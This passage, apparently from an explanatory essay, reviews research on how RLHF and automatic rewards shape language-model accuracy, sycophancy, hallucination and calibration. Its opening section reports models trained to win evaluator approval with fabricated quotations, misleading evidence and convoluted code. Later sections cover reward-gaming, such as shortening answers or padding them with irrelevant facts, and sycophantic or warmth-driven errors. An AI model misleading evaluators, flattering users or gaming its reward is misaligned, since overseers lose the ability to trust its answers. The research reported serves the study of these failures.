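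Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests. Each program had 34 tests on average.

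The researchers trained two small models with about 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they used an automatic check that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. They based this check on a pilot study, which had found that people test a program with only two or three simple tests. The check matched human judgments nearly as well as two people's judgments matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). Because the check only imitates hurried people, the programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings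 themselves.

A separate group of people then evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators for the question task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. Each task used 250 questions.

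In all three set-ups, training barely changed how often the model was correct. It did change what the evaluators thought:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
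| Programs: the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

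Evaluators made more errors without putting in less effort. On the question task, they used their full three minutes in both conditions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question set-ups and for 90% in programming, although with only ten programmers the last result barely reaches statistical significance.

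The answers suggest an explanation. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the evidence looked relevant and the arguments were consistent. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were more tangled, which made people rely on a few tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

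The reward favored arguments that looked sound, so training made them more frequent, just as it made the fluently stated birthday more frequent in the example. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward, given only when a program passed all its tests or an answer was right, and had people evaluate 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On programs, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. On questions, the model's explanations were mostly unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for explaining well, and evaluators often chose "not sure". These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning itself, rather than the choice of reward, caused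 the problem.

Both models are old and were small even for their time, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. More capable models make fewer errors on tasks like these, but the remaining errors may well be harder for a reader with three minutes to notice.

### Agreement and warmth

Raters and users also have opinions, so ratings can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user mistakenly writes that Kalai was born on 12 March and asks for a birthday message. A reply that accepts the date is pleasant to read, and a rater who doesn't know the date is wrong has little reason to mark the reply down. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, describes assuming that the user is right as a path to greater apparent helpfulness.

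Sycophancy can make a model get facts wrong that it gets right when nobody contradicts it. The same critique cites an experiment in which performance on simple arithmetic fell drastically when a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of error, though it would help with an invented birthday, where the model doesn't know the correct answer.

The standard reference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Wen and colleagues cite it as evidence that people approve of flawed answers when those answers are sycophantic, and that training a model to be helpful can increase sycophancy. They also note that its main experiments used natural prompts, but in the part with human judges, the researchers explicitly told the model to deceive the judges. Approval from ordinary users can also increase sycophancy,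 as an update to GPT-4o showed in April 2025.

The problem has since become less obvious, but it persists. *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a report by the Bulgarian news service БНТ Новини, describes a test by researchers in Würzburg, Germany. They wrote 192 messages in which a person describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behavior, justifies it, and asks whether it was all right. The chatbots objected in about nine out of ten cases. Some chatbots agreed more readily in morally grey areas, such as telling a partner a white lie to avoid an argument. The models were at least a year old, each conversation had only one question and one answer, and the test concerned moral judgment more than fact. According to the same report, even Google's newest Gemini model falls short of the company's own target for a well-balanced system.

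Raters may also reward warmth, which needn't change any fact in an answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested at the Oxford Internet Institute whether training for warmth affects accuracy. They trained five models to give warmer answers and compared each with its original. They instructed a model to rewrite answers with empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, while leaving all factual details unchanged. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes these instructions.

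The warm models nevertheless made more errors, including false medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. According to Khaleej Times' *Friendly AI chatbots more prone to errors, new study finds* (2026), one original model confirmed that the Apollo moon landings were real and called the evidence overwhelming, while its warm version cited "lots of differing opinions". The effect was stronger when users expressed sadness. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report a 40% increase in agreement with users' false beliefs.

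The size of the overall effect depends on which results are compared. The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while Khaleej Times reports an average rise of 7.43 points from original rates of 4% to 35% across tasks. That average is below the abstract's range, so the two figures must cover different sets of results. Both rises are large compared with the lowest original error rate, 4%.

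Models trained to be cold made fewer errors, so a change of style doesn't by itself cause mistakes. The warm models did as well as before on standard tests, and a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy. The study shows that a tone people like can come with errors. But the researchers produced the warmth with example answers, not ratings, so the study doesn't show how much warmth RLHF adds or how many errors result.

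People also trust misinformation more when a chatbot delivers it in conversation, according to a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar reported in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). This happened even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar's explanation is that a conversational reply seems tailored to the person's own question. The participants were users rather than paid raters, but raters read the same kind of text and may respond in the same way.

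### Better conditions for raters

Expert raters are the obvious remedy, and a small increase in knowledge could have a large effect because training exaggerates small majorities, whether they favor the truth or an error. In the example, 20% of raters knew Kalai's birthday and the fluent wrong answer won 60% of comparisons. If 40% knew it and the others behaved as before, the wrong answer would win only 45%. With the same starting odds and penalty, the model would give the wrong answer about 27% of the time instead of 88%.

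But raters' expertise has to match the question. Wen and colleagues removed weak evaluators after a trial round, keeping 35 of 45 for the questions and 10 of 20 for the programs, but those who remained still accepted many wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. This prevents uninformed votes but leaves the hardest topics without ratings, so the reward model scores them based on what it learned from other comparisons.

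More time helps with some tasks. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as the evaluators had. The groups without a time limit did well enough that researchers used their answers as the standard. Yet the reward model trained on unhurried judgments produced the largest rise in evaluators' error rates. The evaluators in that test were still in a hurry, so the result suggests that careful ratings during training don't protect a hurried reader afterwards. It doesn't show that careful raters would have been fooled too.

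At fifteen minutes each, rating InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would take 8,250 hours. Wen and colleagues consider judgments by groups of experts with unlimited time too costly for large-scale training.

InstructGPT probably succeeded with summaries largely because evaluators had a source to check them against, but having the source isn't enough. In the question task, evaluators had the whole passage, and the trained model picked out fragments that seemed to support its wrong answer. An evaluator who checked only those fragments would find that they really came from the passage. According to McVerry, Liao and Sundar found that verification tools can help restore users' skepticism. Such tools help only people who use them, and they bring in the source's errors, so a rater who finds a web page with the wrong birthday will reject the right date more confidently than before.

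Researchers have also tried critique assistance, in which another model lists possible errors in an answer and the rater decides whether they are real. Checking a specific claim is often much quicker than searching for an unknown mistake. If the model flags a line of code as failing on an empty list, for example, the rater can run the program and see. Wen and colleagues cite two OpenAI papers on the method, one by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by McAleese and colleagues (2024). In a related method, debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Parrish and colleagues concluded in 2022 that two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

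It isn't clear how well any of this works against errors that training has made convincing. Among the studies Wen and colleagues reviewed, Saunders and colleagues tested their method on subtle, misleading errors, but most of the others did not. A detector that uses a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

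Critiques can introduce errors. A critic may report a bug that doesn't exist, and a rater who trusts it will reject a correct program. If developers train the critic on ratings as well, it can earn a high reward for convincing but false criticism, just as the original model could for convincing but false answers. The critic also can't correct Kalai's birthday if its training data never contained the date. It could still warn that a precise date for a little-known person looks invented, which might lead a rater to prefer "I don't know".

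## Automatic checks and the errors they miss

An automatic check replaces the rater's judgment with a rule. In the simplest verifiable reward, an answer gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, regardless of how friendly or persuasive it is. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, their models gave correct answers more often.

For a mathematics problem, a program usually compares the final result with a stored answer and ignores the working. For code, it runs unit tests, which feed the code known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. For a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, a proof checker accepts the proof only if every line follows from the rules. This is the strongest guarantee of the three, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original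 question in ordinary language.

### One group of answers

Training adjusts the weights by comparing these ones and zeros within a group, as described earlier. Suppose a model answers the question "What is 16/64 in lowest terms?" four times, and the stored answer is 1/4.

| Working | Result | Reward for the result | Compared with the average of 0.5 | Reward for result and steps | Compared with the average of 1 |
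|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| B: crosses out the 6 in both numbers | 1/4 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C: divides both numbers by 8 and stops | 2/8 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D: divides by 16 but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 3 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

If only the result counts, A and B each score 0.5 above the average. The training program applies that figure to every token of each answer, so all of the text, including the working, becomes more probable.

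Crossing out the sixes is not valid. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. It happens to give the right answer for 16/64, so training reinforces B's invalid step as strongly as A's valid one. C's division is correct, but training makes it less probable because the model stopped too early.

How strongly training reinforces A depends on how the other answers in the group scored. If A had been the only right answer, the average score would have been 0.25, and A would have scored 0.75 above it. If all four answers had passed, the scores would not have changed the model, even if all four had crossed out the sixes.

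Checking results over many problems does correct this kind of mistake. Crossing out digits works for only a handful of fractions, so the trick usually earns 0 where a valid method earns 1. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) argues more generally that wrong reasoning in mathematics usually spoils the final answer, so rewarding right answers improves reasoning more there than in other fields. On a yes-or-no question, a worthless argument reaches the right answer about half the time. Giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else also favors a blind guess over "I don't know", but developers can fix this by changing the scoring.

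### Checking the steps

The alternative is to check each step of the working. Lightman and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by training verifiers, models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right. In outcome supervision, the verifier learns from whether the final answer was correct. As *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out, this rewards the verifier for approving a flawed solution that reached the right answer by luck. In process supervision, people mark every step as right or wrong, and the verifier learns to predict their marks. The same review puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

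In a smaller experiment in the paper, the researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained verifiers that differed only in the kind of supervision. To save labor, they used a large verifier instead of people to supply the judgments. Step-by-step supervision produced clearly better verifiers at every amount of data. Judging whole solutions with the large verifier also worked noticeably better than comparing final answers with a key, probably because a key accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers caution that their problem set, MATH, arguably exaggerates this weakness. The experiments also concern models that judge solutions, so the 8% doesn't show how much step rewards would improve a model that writes solutions.

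Marking steps by hand is expensive. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. The reward is the score for the final answer plus the average sentence score. The last two columns of the table apply this rule to the fraction, counting a valid step as 1 and an invalid one as 0. Training no longer reinforces B's trick or discourages C's division. The repair is only partial, because B would still score above the average in a group without A.

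### Splitting a text into claims

Rewards for mathematics and code don't seem to make a model more accurate about facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six tests that call for long factual answers. Sources supported 55.0% of the claims made by DeepSeek-V3, but only 44.7% of those made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen 2.5 and the reasoning model QwQ, the figures were 51.4% and 38.3%. The researchers suspect that training aimed at logical problems neglected factual accuracy.

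A biography has no single final answer to check, so *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) scored such texts claim by claim. In one example, a model-written biography describes the musician Yo-Yo Ma as a renowned flutist born in Paris in 1951. GPT-3.5 splits the text into single claims, and a smaller model compares each claim with Ma's Wikipedia article. The birthplace is correct, but the year and instrument are wrong, since Ma was born in 1955 and plays the cello. If the biography contained only these three claims, its score would be one third.

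The researchers had a model write ten biographies of each person, which gives 45 possible pairs, and treated the higher-scoring biography in each pair as the better one. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization. This required no human checking, whereas professional fact-checkers in an earlier project took about nine minutes per biography and cost about $2,000 for 505 biographies.

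Before this training, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights made 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims per biography. Afterward it made 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect claims, raising the share of correct claims from 70% to 90%. On medical questions the share rose from 64% to 78%, and the number of correct claims rose slightly, from 11.8 to 12.5. Since the number of correct claims rose on both tasks, the model had not improved its score by saying less.

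An automatic score can rise without any real gain, so Tian and colleagues also paid people to count the errors made by an older model, Llama 1. These people rated its biographies 58% accurate before training and 85% after, while the automatic check scored them 67% and 92%. The check overestimated accuracy by about eight points both times, but the improvement was real. It underestimated accuracy on medical answers, scoring them 53% before training and 81% after, compared with people's ratings of 66% and 84%.

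Training on pairs of whole texts has the same weakness as the fraction example. If the better biography contains nine true sentences and one false one, training makes the false sentence more probable too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) prevents this by scoring each sentence separately. The model learns only from the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one.

### Saying less, or saying something else

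The easiest way to raise the share of supported claims is to make fewer of them. Chen and colleagues used the following reward, which shows the problem in numbers:

supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1)

An answer with 40 claims, of which sources support 30, gets 30/41, or 0.73. An answer with three claims, all supported, gets 3/4, or 0.75. The short answer wins although it contains a tenth as many facts. (The added 1 prevents division by zero. It also holds down the shortest answers, since a single true claim gets only 0.5.)

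One remedy is a bonus for detail, equal to a chosen weight times the natural logarithm of 1 plus the number of supported claims. With a weight of 0.01, the long answer scores slightly higher than the short one, at 0.766 compared with 0.764. Raising the weight to 0.1 widens the gap to 1.08 compared with 0.89.

The bonus creates a new loophole because it also rewards facts that are irrelevant to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore added a second bonus for answers that a language model judges to be better than the original model's.

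The researchers tried several combinations on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The figures are averages over the six tests. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
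| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, comparison (0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second reward scores highest on factuality but produces the worst answers, which the researchers attributed to general statements that were true but irrelevant. For their main model, they chose the share of supported claims plus the comparison, without the bonus for detail. Although Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy alone leads to much shorter answers, the number of supported claims in this table rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and irrelevance seems to have been the bigger problem. Answers did get shorter when they fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, which cut the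 number of supported claims to 17.5.

They also tried direct preference optimization, as Tian and colleagues had. It reached 67.8% accuracy, almost the same as the main model, with 25.7 supported claims per answer, but GPT-4o chose its answers only 37.8% of the time.

On biographies, the share of the main model's claims that were supported rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half still failed the check. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results because they considered it too expensive, citing an earlier estimate of $4 per answer. They also acknowledge that training may have adapted the model to the quirks of VeriScore, the claim checker they used. They reduced this risk by using different models to run the checker in training and in the final test.

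*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared for each question before training. A checklist can reveal omissions, which measuring the share of an answer's claims that are supported can't, but a person or program has to choose the facts on it. The method also subtracts points for excessive length and adds a reward from a model of human preferences, so it still uses ratings to guard against the weaknesses of the automatic check.

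### A real source that doesn't support the claim

The checkers described so far look for any source that supports a claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name the source themselves and report its content correctly. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the first answer, another language model asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge, also built on a language model, then searches for the source and reads its text, including PDF files.

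A claim can fail because the source doesn't exist, the citation is wrong, or a real source doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. For example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would have missed the error.

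Web search mostly cures the made-up sources. The table shows error rates without and with search:

| Model | Average of the four fields | Research questions: source missing or miscited | Research questions: content not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% → 30.2% | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% → 38.2% | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears all over the web, while its details usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Search didn't help everywhere. With search, Claude's error rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT's error rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

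The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* sets these results against a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that language models no longer hallucinate. The results do contradict him, but the questions are meant to be hard, and the average failure rate of 30% includes some true claims. A claim also fails if its source supports only part of it, or if the citation gets a single detail wrong, such as the year. In programming, the figure is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or option, so the average combines shares of claims with a share of answers.

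The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers on research questions. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. An older checker called SAFE, which reads only search-result snippets, agreed with them 81.8% of the time. A snippet can leave out the passage that confirms a true claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to confirm a false one. A reward based on snippets would pass both kinds of error on to the model.

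Error rates rose in later turns in the three fields with citations. The earlier answers are part of the context, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first answers to research questions reappeared later. The error rate fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Results for newer models come from other tests and aren't comparable with these. *HalluWorld* (2026) avoids the problem of finding sources by asking about artificial worlds in which every detail is known. On its hardest grid tasks, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% in the better of its two settings. The older o3 did slightly better, at 15.5%. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's testing fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The drop is large, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and a low average on one test is weak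 evidence of accuracy on niche facts with detailed citations, where Fan and colleagues found most errors.

### Disputed facts and missing sources

A checker needs a source, and sources can disagree. If 70% of pages give a politician's birthday as 12 May and 30% give it as 21 May, a checker that accepts any supporting page rewards both dates, while one that relies on a single encyclopedia rewards that encyclopedia's date, even if it is wrong. In a real dispute, such as when two medical guidelines recommend different treatments, a good answer would describe the disagreement. A claim-by-claim score can accept such an answer but doesn't particularly encourage it, because an answer that reports only one guideline also gets full marks.

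An automatic checker can't tell a true claim from an invented one if no source exists. If a model gives Kalai's birthday correctly, a checker that finds no page with the date will mark it as unsupported. Tian and colleagues call this a key limitation and used only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia articles. Under HalluHard's instructions for legal claims, the judge counts a claim as a hallucination if it can't find the cited authority, but not if it finds the website and can't open the page.

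Tian and colleagues also tested a method that uses no sources. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. This would catch the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it would give a perfect score to a misconception that the model repeats every time. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 2's biographies from 70% to 85%, a smaller gain than the check against Wikipedia produced. The number of correct claims fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.3.

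### Answers that arrive later

*Future-as-Label* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards have so far required an answer that a program can check during training. It extends them to events whose outcome becomes known later, such as an election. The model makes a forecast, and the outcome later determines its reward. The paper reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration over pretrained models.

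Most work of this kind trains models on past events, whose outcomes are already known. Developers have to keep those outcomes out of the model's training text and search results, or the model can look them up. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by using events that haven't happened yet. Its software stores each forecast along with the reasoning and searches that led to it. Once the outcome is known, the software uses this record to calculate the reward and update the weights. Three openly available models made better forecasts over successive days of training. The drawback is that a forecast about next year can't improve the model before next year.

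A forecast is usually a probability, so scoring it only as right or wrong is too coarse. A common alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites two studies by Turtel and colleagues in which training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%.

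The same paper warns that after enough training, forecasts may drift toward 0% or 100%. Suppose a model gives four forecasts for rain tomorrow: 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. It rains, so the rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, and their average is −0.155. Training reinforces the 90% forecast most, because its reward is 0.145 above the average, while the reward for 70% is only 0.065 above it. Yet 70% may have been the best possible forecast from what anyone knew the day before. Dry days after similar forecasts have the opposite effect, and over many different events the two effects balance at the right probability. If training repeats the same events too often, the model can learn their outcomes instead, and the effects no longer balance. One remedy is to stop training early.

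These methods mostly treat each forecast as something made once. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains models to revise their forecasts over time, much as a person following an election does when new polls come in. The model researches the same question on several dates, each time using only the information available by then, and the eventual outcome determines the reward for its decisions on every date.

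## Calibration describes many answers, not one

Researchers can also use the Brier score to judge a model's confidence in a single fact, such as someone's birthday. But they can assess its calibration only over many answers, as with the weather forecaster.

### The measures

A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if this holds for every confidence level p that it uses:

share of correct answers among those given with confidence p = p

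A test rarely contains enough answers with a confidence of, say, exactly 73%. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, usually ten, each covering ten percentage points. In each bin they take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, ignoring its sign. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (bin's share of the answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

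An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten points on average.

Suppose three people answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. A says "60% sure" every time. B says "90%" for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and "30%" for the other 50, of which 15 are right. C gives the same answers as B but adds ten percentage points to each confidence level.

| Person | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
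|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% for one half, 30% for the other | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 100% for one half, 40% for the other | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's figures help a listener choose which answers to check. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A's figures are all the same, so A scores 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. C ranks the answers as B does and gets the same AUROC, though C's figures are ten points too high.

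The Brier score responds to both properties. A says "60%" every time and scores 0.24. B improves on that by 0.09 because it separates better answers from worse ones, and C loses 0.01 of that improvement, the square of its ten-point error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can lower its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, as A does. They also warn that ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins.

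### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. The most direct is to use the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but poorly for longer answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but each has its own probability, which tends to be lower for the longer versions.

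Repeated sampling, which Tian and colleagues used to score claims without a source, avoids this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues used another language model to group the sampled answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence.

The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, apparently as a by-product of next-word prediction. Models with post-training were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers argue that pretraining can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer, which is much harder when the answer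 depends on a long piece of reasoning. They fully proved one of the three steps in this argument and support the other two with weaker results and the experiments.

Users usually see only the model's own words, such as "I'm 80% sure", and its behavior, such as hedging or declining to answer, not its word probabilities or repeated samples. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these measures of confidence aren't interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated word probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies which measure was tested and on which questions.

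### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. The report doesn't give the ECE between stages of post-training, so it doesn't show which stage caused the increase.

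Developers have published little of this kind since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any. They call the review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the evidence on recent models comes from outside researchers working with models whose weights are public.

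*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six such models before and after post-training, again using MMLU and the probabilities of the answer letters. It also tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which presents the text as messages between a user and an assistant.

| Model (billions of weights) | Accuracy, pretrained → post-trained in chat format | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained in chat format |
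|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Post-training itself raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. These figures are based on the model's confidence in all four options of each question, not only the one it would choose.

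The loss of calibration can outweigh the gain in accuracy. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 77.2% to 82.5% on a corrected version of MMLU, but its ECE also rose, from 0.031 to 0.127, and its Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.123 to 0.136.

### Which stage does the damage

Researchers disagree about which part of post-training is responsible. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) blame instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on either Alpaca, a set of examples that GPT-3 generated from 175 human-written tasks, or a more varied set from volunteers. They then measured word probabilities on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and MMLU.

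Calibration generally got worse, and more so with longer training. Training on Alpaca did the most harm, which the researchers attributed to its repetitive content. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, limited the damage. When the researchers applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca, they found no significant further loss of calibration, even after three passes through the data.

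This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. The rankings came from GPT-4, not from people. The researchers also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and they had just found that LoRA protects calibration. And they started from a model whose calibration was already poor.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer to a set of common-sense questions. Models trained only on example answers used a range of scores, while versions also trained on preferences mostly gave scores near 10.

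To find out why, the researchers took pairs of identical answers and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low one (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the answer with the high score, even when the answer was bad. When the researchers attached the high score to the worse of two different answers, the reward models picked the better one much less often. A language model trained with these reward models can get higher rewards by sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

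Leng and colleagues' calibration results are less clear than this explanation suggests. They write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their table shows a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B. For Mistral 7B without written reasoning, ECE rose in five of six comparisons, but by less than two points each time.

One of the Llama results shows how ECE can fall while confidence rises. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, RLHF raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If confidence exceeded accuracy throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. The model was almost always certain both before and after, and ECE fell because it solved more problems. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the same effect in its reinforcement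 learning experiments.

Results from a variant of the training better support Leng and colleagues' explanation. They added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the ordinary reward model scored those answers together with their stated confidence. Without written reasoning, Llama had a higher ECE after this training than after ordinary RLHF on five of the six tests. Its AUROC on the common-sense questions fell from 0.58 to 0.51, so its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

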